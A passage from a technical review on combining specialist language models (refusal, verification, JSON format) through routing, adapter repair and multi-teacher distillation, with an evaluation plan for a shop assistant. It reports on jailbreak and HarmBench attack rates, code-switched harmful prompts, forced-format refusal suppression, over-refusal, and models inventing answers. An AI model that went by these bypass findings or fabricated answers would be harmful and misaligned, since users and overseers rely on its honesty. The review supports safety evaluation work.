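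The shop could label its own replies in the same way, but it would need examples that combine behaviours, which splitting was supposed to make unnecessary. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also base their gate only on the output of the model's first layer. That may be enough to predict a bracket or a number, but recognising that an address belongs to someone else probably takes more processing. They did not test refusals or strict format compliance.

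Including JSON examples in both the verification and refusal data would probably be simpler. The gate would then have one fewer behaviour to switch between, and the specialists would learn to write in the format the software needs.

### Gates that decide when to refuse

Refusal suits routing better when harmful prompts are easy to recognise. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe℃*, add safety specialists to only three layers of a model. They choose the layers where a simple classifier can best distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and add three trainable copies of the feed-forward part to each. Training has two stages:

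1. The safety copies and the gate train on 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers, while the original part is switched off.
2. The gate alone trains on the same prompts plus 915 harmless ones. It learns to favour the safety copies for harmful prompts and the original part for harmless ones.

The operator can then adjust a safety setting, T, between 0 and 1 without further training. It changes the gate's scores as follows, where C is a constant:

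original part: score + (0.5 − T) C

each safety copy: score + (T − 0.5) C / 3

At T = 0.5, the method favours neither the safety copies nor the original part. Raising T towards 1 favours the safety copies, and lowering it towards 0 favours the original part. The method also makes the choice between them sharper when T is near 0 or 1.

At T = 0.5, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe replies to 90.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 65.2% originally and 77.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset. It still answered 94.0% of XSTest prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 40.4% to 72.4% on jailbreak prompts, but the share of XSTest prompts it answered fell from 96.4% to 82.0%, so the gate didn't prevent over-refusal. The jailbreak scores are generous because Sun and colleagues counted a reply as safe if a judge model rated its harm below 5 on a scale of 1 to 5.

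An adjustable setting would help the shop, which might want a stricter assistant for account questions than for product advice. But a gate trained to recognise harmful prompts could easily miss one that looks harmless, such as the request to redirect someone else's order.

Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*, tested a finer division of safety data. Their examples cover harm, hallucination, jailbreaks, privacy, over-refusal, policy violations and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model processes). An embedding model places each prompt in a space with one axis per category. Seven LoRA adapters also have positions in this space, and compete for training data by moving to where they can claim a larger share of it:

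adapter's share of a prompt = its closeness to the prompt / all the adapters' closeness added together

These shares determine how much each adapter learns from a prompt during training and which adapter answers it later, so no gate has to be trained. For about 90% of held-out prompts, the adapter with the largest share also had the lowest loss.

The original data included unsafe answers, which made the model far more harmful than its base model. But 94% of HarmBench prompts went to one adapter, which handled several kinds of harmful request. Lovett and colleagues retrained that adapter on safe answers and left the routing and the other six adapters unchanged. The table gives percentages, and the XSTest figures are rough because a word-matching program identified the refusals.

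| Adapters retrained | Successful HarmBench attacks | IFEval | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 30.9 | 0.4 | 95.0 |
| The mixed-harm adapter | 1.6 | 29.8 | 6.8 | 81.9 |
| That one and the harmful-content adapter | 1.6 | 29.9 | 30.9 | 12.1 |
| All seven | 0.0 | 25.3 | 36.9 | 5.5 |

Retraining one adapter almost eliminated successful HarmBench attacks and barely affected instruction following. Retraining the privacy adapter on the same examples had almost no effect on the attacks, which confirms that the routing had identified the right adapter. On a second split of the data, a similar repair cut successful attacks from 59.8% to 4.6%.

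The HarmBench score overstates the repair, because the model still answered about 82% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Retraining a second adapter fixed most of these failures but made the model refuse nearly a third of the harmless prompts.

The repair also mostly undid damage from the training data. Attacks on the base model succeeded 5% to 6% of the time, and resetting the faulty adapter to the base model cut the success rate to 6.3%. The base model scored 40.5% on IFEval, so every version in the table had lost some instruction following.

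Lovett and colleagues also trained the routed adapters and a single adapter on a corrected dataset with safe answers. Both resisted nearly all HarmBench attacks, but the routed adapters scored 27.4% on IFEval, compared with 16.9% for the single adapter. Routing therefore preserved instruction following better than mixed training did, although training seven adapters took seven times as much computation.

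For the shop, being able to repair one specialist without disturbing the others may be a better reason to use routing than any improvement in average scores. Such repairs depend on the router sending similar failures to the same specialist, which is more likely for openly harmful requests than for redirected orders.

### Interference inside a routed model

Two kinds of data can interfere with each other if they share trainable weights, even when a gate separates them well. In *Routing Is Not Enough*, Chowdhury, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) attached LoRA adapters to the routed components of existing models and trained them on Python code mixed with other text. In the main experiment, code and biomedical text used almost entirely different components, with an average overlap of 0.056 on a scale from 0 (none shared) to 1 (identical).

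Adding biomedical text nevertheless made the model much worse at predicting code. Its perplexity on code, a measure of prediction error, was 392 after training on code alone, 613 when a fifth of the data was biomedical, and 1,075 when half was. Even the model trained on code alone predicted code poorly, so the size of the effect may be different in well-trained models.

Some of the damage came from training on less code. Chowdhury and colleagues measured this effect in another model, using code and maths. Perplexity was 28.5 with the full amount of code, 35.4 with half the code alone, and 40.5 when maths replaced the missing half. The reduction in code therefore accounts for about 58% of the increase from 28.5 to 40.5, and interference could account for the remaining 42% or so.

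They blame nearly perpendicular gradients competing inside the same adapter, but this explanation is incomplete. If η is the learning rate, a small training step on biomedical text changes the loss on code by approximately

−η g(code) · g(biomedical)

This is close to zero when the gradients are perpendicular, so the damage must come from effects that the approximation leaves out, such as interactions that build up over many steps.

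The proposed remedy, SpawnLoRA, adds separate gated adapters inside a component when training on the two kinds of data seems to conflict. When half the data was biomedical, it reduced the increase in perplexity from 683 to 614 in the first model, a difference within the variation between runs, and from 60 to 33 in the second.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained on both kinds of data together, so this exact problem wouldn't arise between specialists with entirely separate adapters. But many routed models share some weights. Morrison and colleagues average any attention layers that changed during specialist training, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues merge their attention adapters, so both could still suffer some of the losses of merging. The shop could avoid this by keeping each adapter whole and choosing one per prompt, but then each reply would again come from only one specialist.

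## Can the specialists teach a single model instead?

A routed model needs its specialists every time it answers. Developers can instead use the specialists only during training, as teachers for a single student model. The student takes as little compute to run as a merged model. Several companies built their 2026 models this way, using a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

### How a specialist scores the student's answer

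Each training step has four parts:

1. The developer draws a prompt, and its category determines which specialist acts as the teacher.
2. The student writes an answer.
3. At each position in that answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

If p(v) is the student's probability for token v at some position and q(v) is the teacher's, the loss at that position is

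KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The full loss averages this over positions and prompts.

Suppose a customer of the electronics shop asks for a neighbour's address, and the student has already written `{"answer": "`. The next word could be "That", as in "That order went to 14 Elm Road", or "I", as in "I can't share that". The probabilities below are invented, and the last row combines all other tokens into one.

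| Next token | Student | Refusal teacher | log(q/p) | Push on the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That" | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 | −0.61 |
| "I" | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.98 | +0.53 |
| Any other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.08 |

The loss is 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.78. The last column, p × (log(q/p) + loss), gives the direction in which a small training step moves each token's score before the softmax. The student becomes less likely to start a disclosure and more likely to start a refusal.

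A version that takes less compute uses only the token that the student wrote. If the student wrote "That", the signal is −1.79, and training makes "That" less likely. Over many samples, this averages out to the same update, but each individual update is noisier. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the versions on a student that handles images and text. After 50 updates, the single-token signal had raised the student's average benchmark score by 0.5 points, while signals covering 16, 128 or all tokens had raised it by 1.7 to 2.0.

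The order of the two models in the divergence also matters. Putting the student first makes the loss large when the student gives high probability to a token that the teacher gives low probability, such as the start of a disclosure. It also lets the student learn just one of the teacher's several refusal wordings with only a small loss, whereas putting the teacher first would require the student to cover all of them.

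### Why the student writes its own answers

The simpler alternative is to train the student on the specialists' answers with supervised learning. During training, the student then only continues text that a specialist wrote, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself, so if it begins an answer with "That order went", it gets a training signal at that point.

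The quality of this signal depends on the teacher. A refusal specialist that was never trained on half-finished disclosures might complete the address, and the student would learn to do the same. The shop should test its refusal specialist on answers that begin badly before using it as a teacher.

The measured benefit of on-policy training varies. Chang and colleagues' student scored 69.8 after training on its own answers and 68.6 after training from the same starting point on fixed answers from the teachers. They also cite a study of text specialists in which carefully tuned training on the teachers' answers worked as well as on-policy training.

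### Branch and Consolidate

In November 2026, Liang, Qu and colleagues argued in *Branch and Consolidate* that most earlier studies had used easy cases, in which the specialists stayed close to their base model. Their own six specialists went through large-scale supervised training and then reinforcement learning. One covered instruction following, the others covered perception, business tasks and reasoning, and none covered safety. A second experiment used five public specialists in medicine, law, finance, instruction following and tool use.

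The table shows retention, calculated from average scores.

| Method | Six industrial specialists (%) | Five public specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weights | 24.1 | 26.1 |
| Same loss on the specialists' own answers | 24.2 | 51.8 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 30.0 | 71.0 |
| IM-MOPD, the strongest earlier method | 79.8 | 94.1 |
| Branch and Consolidate, main stage | 91.3 | 95.7 |
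| Branch and Consolidate, with refinement | 97.0 | 97.5 |

On the industrial specialists, writing its own answers gained the student only about six percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the rest of the recipe, which adds four things to plain distillation:

- **A merged start.** The student begins as an equal average of the base model and all the specialists.
- **Chosen prompts.** Each specialist mainly teaches prompts that it gets right and the base model gets wrong. Later in training, prompts that the student has failed come back until it answers them correctly.
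- **Equal weight for each teacher.** The loss is averaged over the tokens of each answer, then over each teacher's prompts, and finally over the teachers.
- **An anchor.** A frozen copy of the merged start acts as one more teacher, on prompts the base model already answers well. This limits how far the student drifts.

Liang and colleagues then changed one part at a time.

| Change to the main stage | Retention (%) |
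|---|---|
| None | 91.3 |
| Start from the base model | 71.4 |
| Choose prompts at random | 77.4 |
| Don't repeat failed prompts | 85.3 |
| Average the loss over all tokens | 60.7 |
| Remove the anchor | 60.8 |
| Use only the token the student wrote | 72.6 |
| Put the teacher first in the divergence | 44.6 |

Starting the student from the merged model helps because a teacher's feedback is easier to use when the student's likeliest tokens are already similar to the teacher's. For instruction following, the base model and the specialist shared 77.6% of their 32 likeliest tokens on average. Merging raised the overlap to 83.2%.

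Averaging over all tokens gives more weight to teachers whose prompts lead to long answers. This could be a serious problem for refusals. If a typical refusal has 20 tokens and a typical policy explanation has 200, the refusal teacher would get 9% of the weight, even if both teachers had the same number of prompts.

These percentages make small differences look large, because the six specialists beat the base model by only 3.57 points on average. Ten percentage points of retention is about a third of a benchmark point, and the lead over IM-MOPD is 0.62 points. When both used random prompts, the main stage did slightly worse than IM-MOPD, so much of that lead may come from choosing the prompts well.

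The average also hides differences between skills. The final student kept 97% of the instruction-following gain but only 84% of the gain on multi-step business tasks. On perception, its gain was 1.5 times the specialist's. Capping perception at the specialist's score lowers overall retention from 97% to 91%. In the public experiment, the student kept 98% of the instruction-following gain and 70% of the medical gain.

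Distillation can also trade one skill for another. After the main stage, the industrial student had kept only 38% of the general reasoning gain. To refine it, Liang and colleagues averaged its weights with the reasoning specialist's and trained it for ten more updates. The reasoning specialist taught its own prompts, and a frozen copy of the student from before refinement taught most of the others. The averaging had also moved the student away from the specialist in domain reasoning (reasoning within a particular field), so that specialist returned as a teacher too. Retention on general reasoning rose to 92%, but on domain reasoning it fell from 102% to 85%.

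### How much the starting point matters

Chang and colleagues tested merged models as starting points more directly, using five specialists in areas such as scientific reasoning, document reading and operating computer interfaces. They gave each starting model the same 50 updates. A student that matched the best specialist in every area would score 70.9.

| Starting model | Before distillation | After 50 updates |
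|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| Supervised training on pooled data | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Strongest single specialist | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Merge with tuned weights | 68.5 | 69.8 |
| Merge with equal weights | 67.6 | 69.8 |

Before any distillation, the equal merge scored about as well as the base model did after 200 updates. Tuning the merging weights improved the starting score but not the final one, so the shop could skip tuning them, although none of these specialists was trained for refusal, verification or format. The pooled model finished only 0.8 points behind the equal merge, even though its training lacked the reinforcement-learning stage that the specialists had, so a pooled model may also be a reasonable starting point.

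The two studies got different results from averaging the loss over all tokens. Chang and colleagues did this without apparent harm, and an existing method for balancing the teachers lowered their scores. Their merge had already closed 74% of the gap between the base and the best specialists, compared with 24% in Liang and colleagues' industrial experiment. Distillation therefore had less left to improve, and its weighting may have mattered less. The shop's refusals would probably be much shorter than its other answers, so giving each teacher equal weight looks safer.

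### Three models with different sets of teachers

Three technical reports describe complete models that companies built with this method. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used twelve teachers, *Motif 3* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used seven, and *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used four.

| Model | Parameters | Teacher closest to refusal | Closest to verification | Closest to format |
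|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | Safety | Abstention | Instruction following |
| Motif 3 | 314 billion | Chat, which includes safety | Long documents and abstention | Chat, which includes instruction following |
| MNN-Pocket | 0.3 billion | None | None | Instruction following |

Solar Open 2 comes closest to the shop's design, since its twelve specialists include near equivalents of the shop's three. Each specialist went through supervised training and then reinforcement learning before serving as a teacher. The student trained on its own answers, one per prompt, with a loss that compared its probabilities with the teacher's across the whole vocabulary. Park and colleagues used no separate reward for correct answers because they wanted the student to match its teachers, not surpass them.

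Park and colleagues report neither a refusal benchmark nor the teachers' scores, so it is unknown how well distillation preserved the safety behaviour. Their only safety evidence is a blind comparison with another company's model on 835 turns of Korean conversation, in which safety was among the areas where Solar Open 2 had its widest leads. This is encouraging about the finished model, but it doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of the earlier stages. For format, they report a final score of 80.0 on IFBench, again without the teacher's score.

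Motif 3 used the less compute-intensive signal, which covers only the token the student wrote. Its chat teacher learned to respond safely to harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones, but Chung and colleagues report no safety benchmark.

They do describe how they rewarded the chat teacher on Korean tasks. An answer that passed every quality check earned 0.5 if it was shorter than 256 tokens and 1.5 if it had between 512 and 1,023. One check rejected answers that didn't address the request. If the same reward applied to harmful prompts, a brief refusal would earn a third as much as a long one, or possibly nothing if it failed that check. The report doesn't specify whether the reward applied to those prompts, but the shop should check its own rewards for this kind of conflict.

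The abstention teacher's reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partly correct one, 0.333 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Leaving partial answers aside, answering earns more on average than declining whenever the model's chance of being right is above one third. That threshold is far too low for a shop approving refunds. Raising the reward for declining to 0.9 would raise the threshold to 90%. The finished student scored 71.6 on a test of avoiding false answers, but without the teacher's score we can't calculate how much of the teacher's performance it retained.

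MNN-Pocket, a model small enough to run on a phone, learned from specialist teachers in code, maths, knowledge and instruction following. Distillation raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 35.79 to 50.00 and its score on a Chinese version of IFEval by 25.17 points. This is good evidence that a very small model can learn format behaviour from a specialist, though Chen and colleagues don't report the instruction-following specialist's own score.

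MNN-Pocket had no safety teacher, so its refusals had to come from elsewhere in its training. The finished model, tested as part of a voice assistant, scored 97.69 on AdvBench, a test of harmful requests, while the other small models scored between 23 and 93. There is no score from before distillation, so it is unclear whether the four teachers strengthened its refusals, weakened them or left them unchanged. AdvBench also doesn't measure over-refusal.

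Therefore, none of the three reports shows how much refusal behaviour a student model keeps, and the better-measured results for instruction following may not carry over to refusal.

### When one teacher isn't enough

All three models assign each prompt to a single teacher. In MNN-Pocket, the choice depends only on which dataset the prompt came from. This works for a maths problem, but the shop's customer may ask for a neighbour's address when the software requires JSON, and that prompt needs both the refusal and format specialists.

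If the refusal specialist learned only from prose refusals, it may give the opening "{" a probability of 0.1 and "I" a probability of 0.8. A student that gives "{" a probability of 0.6 then gets a signal of −1.79, so training would push it away from JSON as strongly as it pushed it away from disclosing the address. If the prompt went to the format specialist instead, the student could learn to put the address in a valid JSON object.

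A student doesn't always inherit its teacher's weaknesses, though. On TreeBench, a visual reasoning test, Chang and colleagues' merged model scored 46.2, while the specialist assigned to teach that area scored 44.2. After distillation, the student scored 48.4, close to the 48.6 of a specialist in another area. The merge had preserved some of that other specialist's skill, and training with a weaker teacher didn't remove it. This gives some hope that a merged student could keep its JSON skill while learning to refuse. However, the shop's refusal teacher would train the student directly against JSON at the first token, which would probably damage that skill more than a teacher with a slightly lower score would.

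Having several teachers score every answer is an obvious alternative. If the loss is a weighted sum of the divergences from each teacher, the student's best probabilities are

p(v) ∝ q₁(v)^w₁ × q₂(v)^w₂

where the weights w₁ and w₂ sum to 1. The table applies this to the shop's request, again with invented probabilities and equal weights.

| Position and token | Refusal teacher | Format teacher | Student's target |
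|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply: "{" | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Start of the reply: "I" | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Inside the answer field: "That" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Inside the answer field: "I" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The student would usually produce JSON, but it would start to disclose the address more often than it would refuse. In this example, the right token is the most likely one in both places only if the refusal teacher's weight is between about 0.58 and 0.69. Even at 0.63, the student would start a disclosure 38% of the time. Simply averaging teachers is therefore risky when one of them complies with harmful requests.

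Scoring each answer with several teachers also takes more compute. Park and colleagues point out that with one teacher per prompt, the compute needed for scoring doesn't depend on the number of teachers. Scoring each answer with three teachers would triple it.

Another option is to choose a teacher for each token, as does H-OPD, a method Chang and colleagues mention. This resembles a per-token router, but has the advantage that the student has finished its answer before scoring begins. A program could find the braces and field names and assign them to the format teacher, and the text inside the fields to the refusal or verification teacher. This would work best for answers that are already close to valid JSON, which is another reason to start from a merge.

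A simpler solution is to train one teacher in more than one skill. Motif 3's chat teacher learned both safety and instruction following, so it could score a prompt that needs both. The shop could do something similar by using soft specialists as teachers, with JSON refusals in both the refusal data and the format data.

Good teacher models still need suitable prompts. Liang and colleagues' selection rule would select requests that the refusal specialist handles correctly and the base model doesn't. For the shop, "correctly" should mean that the reply protects the address, answers the refund question and is valid JSON. If the rule checked only for a refusal, it would keep prompts on which the teacher refuses in prose instead of JSON.

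## How should a combined model be tested?

Merging, routing and distillation can each produce a model that fails in ways its specialists didn't, so the shop has to test the result as a new model. The shop could run the comparison missing from the literature, because its datasets are small and a program can check many of the replies.

### Checking the specialists first

What looks like a failed merge may be a faulty specialist. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, recommend two checks on every LoRA adapter:

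1. The base model named in the adapter's configuration file must match the intended base exactly, including the version number.
2. The adapter's total change to the weights must exceed a set minimum.

The size of the total change is the length of the adapter's task vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weight changes.

Aharon and colleagues set a minimum adapter size of 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four public adapters passed, with sizes from 1.07 to 16.6. A fifth, listed as a code specialist, had a size of 0.02 and left the model practically unchanged. A sixth had a size of about 46. Its download page listed it for Llama-3.1, but its configuration file named Llama-3. The table shows how accuracy changed on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

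| Adapters added at full strength | Problems correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7 |
| The four that passed | 61.5 |
| Those four and the near-empty one | 61.2 |
| Those four and the mismatched one | 38.1 |

The near-empty adapter did almost no damage, but it would still spoil an experiment because the developer would be merging one fewer specialist than they thought. The mismatched adapter more than tripled the loss. Aharon and colleagues attribute this to the wrong base model, but the adapter's change was also nearly three times as large as any other adapter's, and the experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

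Looking at a few outputs wouldn't have caught the mismatch. On ten short prompts, the mismatched adapter changed the next-token probabilities by an amount within the range of the four good ones. The version check is therefore essential, even for a team that trains its own adapters, because a contractor could easily start from an older release of the base model. In a sample of 80 public adapters found by searching for two base models, only six passed both checks, although many of the others would work on the base they were made for.

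Testing each specialist alone catches adapters that pass both checks but are still weak or harmful. The maths adapter by itself lowered GSM8K accuracy from 70.7% to 66.0%, a loss that a developer might otherwise blame on merging.

### Which models to compare

Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, point out that papers on merging often neglect three baselines: the base model, the individual specialists, and one model trained on all the data. The shop needs all three, and would then add a plain average, a TIES merge, a router and a distilled student to the comparison.

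The mixed model should train on the same examples as the three specialists, for the same total number of steps. Distillation adds further training, so a fair comparison also needs a second mixed model with the same amount of extra training. Giving each method an equal tuning budget is hard. For example, *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) describes tuning the merging coefficient for every rival method that needs no training, but keeping TIES's trimming rate and DARE's dropping rate fixed.

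Overlaps between training and test prompts are also easy to miss when the data comes from public collections. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a project on training models to refuse more sensitively, 37 of the 440 base prompts in one safety test turned out to be in the training data.

### Eight versions of each request

The test prompts could come in matched sets. Each set starts from one scenario, such as a customer who wants a refund and asks about a delivery address, and varies three things:

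- whether the returns policy contradicts the customer's claim or supports it
- whether the address is a neighbour's or the customer's own
- whether the software needs JSON or accepts prose.

This produces 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. One needs all three behaviours, three need two, three need one, and the last is an ordinary request that needs none.

The harmless versions are as important as the others, because they reveal whether a model refuses or contradicts everyone. XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts similarly use the same templates as its 250 safe ones. In the *PsychoSafe* experiments, a special system prompt made models refuse more of the unsafe prompts, but only by making them more cautious in general. This would have looked like pure improvement in a test with no safe prompts.

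The JSON versions should use the same fields as the shop's real software. In Usman's experiments, telling models not to guess at public opinion cut invented answers in prose from 39% to 4%, but the same instruction made no difference to four of six models when a JSON form required an opinion. A required format can also suppress refusals. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that models almost never refused hazardous questions in multiple-choice form, even ones they usually refused in open form.

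The scenarios should also come from the shop's own business, because good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a public reaction in 90% of Usman's trials with a required JSON form, but it never invented what a customer had said in an untranscribed call.

### Replies that are neither refusals nor answers

If a test sorts replies to harmful requests into only "harmful" and "safe", gibberish counts as safe. In *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a 2026 community report from Cohere Labs, volunteers gave Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model, harmful prompts that switched language mid-sentence, for example between English and Hindi. Such a test would have counted 96% of the replies as safe, but the model refused only 66% of the prompts. In the roughly 30% of replies that would have counted as safe but weren't refusals, it answered in the wrong language, treated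 the prompt as a translation exercise or wrote something incoherent.

Those confused replies may not stay harmless. A model that gets better at understanding mixed languages will either refuse such prompts or comply with them, and the volunteers could not predict which.

Merges can cause the same problem, as with the model in Ma and colleagues' experiments that kept repeating "the answer is 42". The shop should therefore score content and format separately, and give incoherent replies their own category. For a request for a neighbour's address in JSON, the scores would be:

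| Reply | Two-way safety test | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines in valid JSON | Safe | Pass | Pass |
| Declines in prose | Safe | Pass | Fail |
| Gives the address in valid JSON | Unsafe | Fail | Pass |
| Repeats a phrase or translates the request | Safe | Incoherent | Usually fail |

A program is better than an AI judge for the checks it can do, such as whether the JSON parses or whether the neighbour's address appears anywhere in the reply. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) measured how often replies to prompts with five instructions followed all five. The rate was 57.4% when a program checked the replies and 81.5% when GPT-4o judged them. Telling a refusal from an incoherent reply still requires an AI judge, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

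### The score table and the worst retention

The results fit in a table with models as rows and behaviours as columns. The scores below are invented, and a real table would have a row for each merge, router and student. Each score is the percentage of prompts that the model handled correctly. The last column uses prompts that need all three behaviours.

| Model | Verification | Refusal | Format | Harmless requests answered | All three together |
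|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 60 | 70 | 92 | 17 |
| Verification specialist | 90 | 65 | 66 | 84 | 30 |
| Refusal specialist | 55 | 95 | 64 | 80 | 27 |
| Format specialist | 48 | 52 | 95 | 94 | 18 |
| Mixed training | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 68 |
| Merge A | 62 | 95 | 95 | 81 | 51 |
| Merge B | 80 | 86 | 89 | 89 | 40 |

Merge A keeps all of the refusal and format gains but only (62 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 30% of the verification gain, for an average retention of 77%. Merge B keeps 74% to 76% of each gain, for an average of 75%. The averages slightly favour Merge A, even though it has lost most of the verification gain. Reporting the worst retention beside the average shows this loss, because the worst is 30% for Merge A and 74% for Merge B. Choudhary and colleagues' linear merge had a similar gap in real scores, with an average retention of 52% and a worst retention of 16%.

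For this reason, Tang and colleagues report the worst retention. They also propose treating safety as a protected category, keeping a person involved in deployment decisions, and never silently dropping a safety adapter because it merges badly.

In their simulations and pilot runs, safety usually suffers, but in Choudhary and colleagues' main merges it was harm grading. The shop should therefore set a minimum score for each of the three behaviours before testing, and reject any model that misses one. The minimum should apply to the model's score rather than to the share of the specialist's gain it keeps, since a model can keep all of a poor specialist's gain and still be poor.

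The combined model also needs a minimum score on harmless requests. No specialist was trained specifically to answer more of them, so there is no gain to retain. If the shop required a score of at least 88%, Merge A would fail.

### Prompts that need all three behaviours

A model can do well on each behaviour and still handle the combined request badly. If each behaviour holds on 90% of prompts, and the failures are independent, all three hold on

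0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%

of prompts. The mixed model in the table comes close to this, with 68%. For Merge B, the same calculation gives 0.80 × 0.86 × 0.89 = 61%, but its joint score is only 40%.

Merge B's separate failure rates are 20%, 14% and 11%. If those rates held in combined requests, at least 55% of prompts would have no failures, even if no two failures fell on the same prompt. A score of 40% therefore means that at least one behaviour fails more often in combined requests than in simple ones. To find out which, the shop can score each behaviour separately on the combined prompts, then look at versions of the prompts that need only two behaviours.

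Merging isn't necessarily the cause, because unmerged models have the same problem. Harada and colleagues gave models between one and ten compatible instructions at once and tried to predict how often they would follow all of them. For five instructions, multiplying the success rates measured for each instruction alone gave predictions that were off by 21 percentage points on average. Using the success rates measured when each instruction appeared with four others cut the error to 4 points, so most of the error came from each instruction being harder to follow when given with others. In a coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines under a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only style instruction, but 2% of the time when there were five others.

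The mixed model is therefore the control. It falls about 5 points short of its expected joint score and Merge B falls 21 points short, so roughly 16 points of Merge B's shortfall probably come from merging. This comparison is fair only if both methods train on the same combined examples, or on none.

Merge A does better than Merge B on combined prompts even though its worst retention is much lower, so neither measure can replace the other. Tam and colleagues found a similar reversal with real language models. They trained specialists on different tasks in different languages, then tested the merges on new pairings of task and language. The merging methods that did better on the original pairings tended to do worse on the new ones. The shop could easily choose the wrong merge if it used only the separate scores.

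### How large a difference has to be

For a pass rate p on n independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model passes 90% of 200 prompts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.042, or about 4 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes about 800 prompts.

The margin of error for retention is wider. The format specialist in the table beats the base model by 25 points, so a 4-point error in a merge's format score changes its retention by about 17 percentage points. Merge A's two-point lead in average retention could therefore easily be chance. The 18-point difference between the two merges' verification scores is too large to be chance.

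Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models prompt by prompt, which gives a narrower margin of error than comparing their averages. Suppose two merges pass 90% and 87% of the same 200 prompts. Treating these as unrelated samples gives a margin of 6 points on the difference. If the merges disagree on only ten prompts, the paired margin is 3.1 points. The 3-point difference is just inside that margin, so it could still be chance.

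Testing many merges makes false discoveries more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. Each comparison had a 5% chance of finding a difference that wasn't there, but 19% of the simulations produced at least one such false difference. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons cut the 19% to 4%. The shop can also make fewer comparisons, for example by testing each combined model only against mixed training.

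These formulas assume independent prompts, but twenty rewordings of one request provide much less information than twenty different requests. In Mandujano Reyes' simulations, ignoring such groups made the standard error too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. The eight versions of a scenario also form a group, so any calculation that pools them should treat the scenario as the unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also compares two sets of replies from the same model, a safeguard the shop could copy. If that comparison regularly finds a difference, the test is faulty.

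Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Khan and colleagues trained their mixed model twice and caution that two runs can show whether training is stable but are too few to estimate its variance well. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin of error on the average score is about 18 points with two runs, 5 with three and 2.5 with five. Five runs of each specialist and of the mixed model would be a sensible minimum. Each of the five merges should use a separately trained set of specialists, because merging the same three again would mostly repeat one result.
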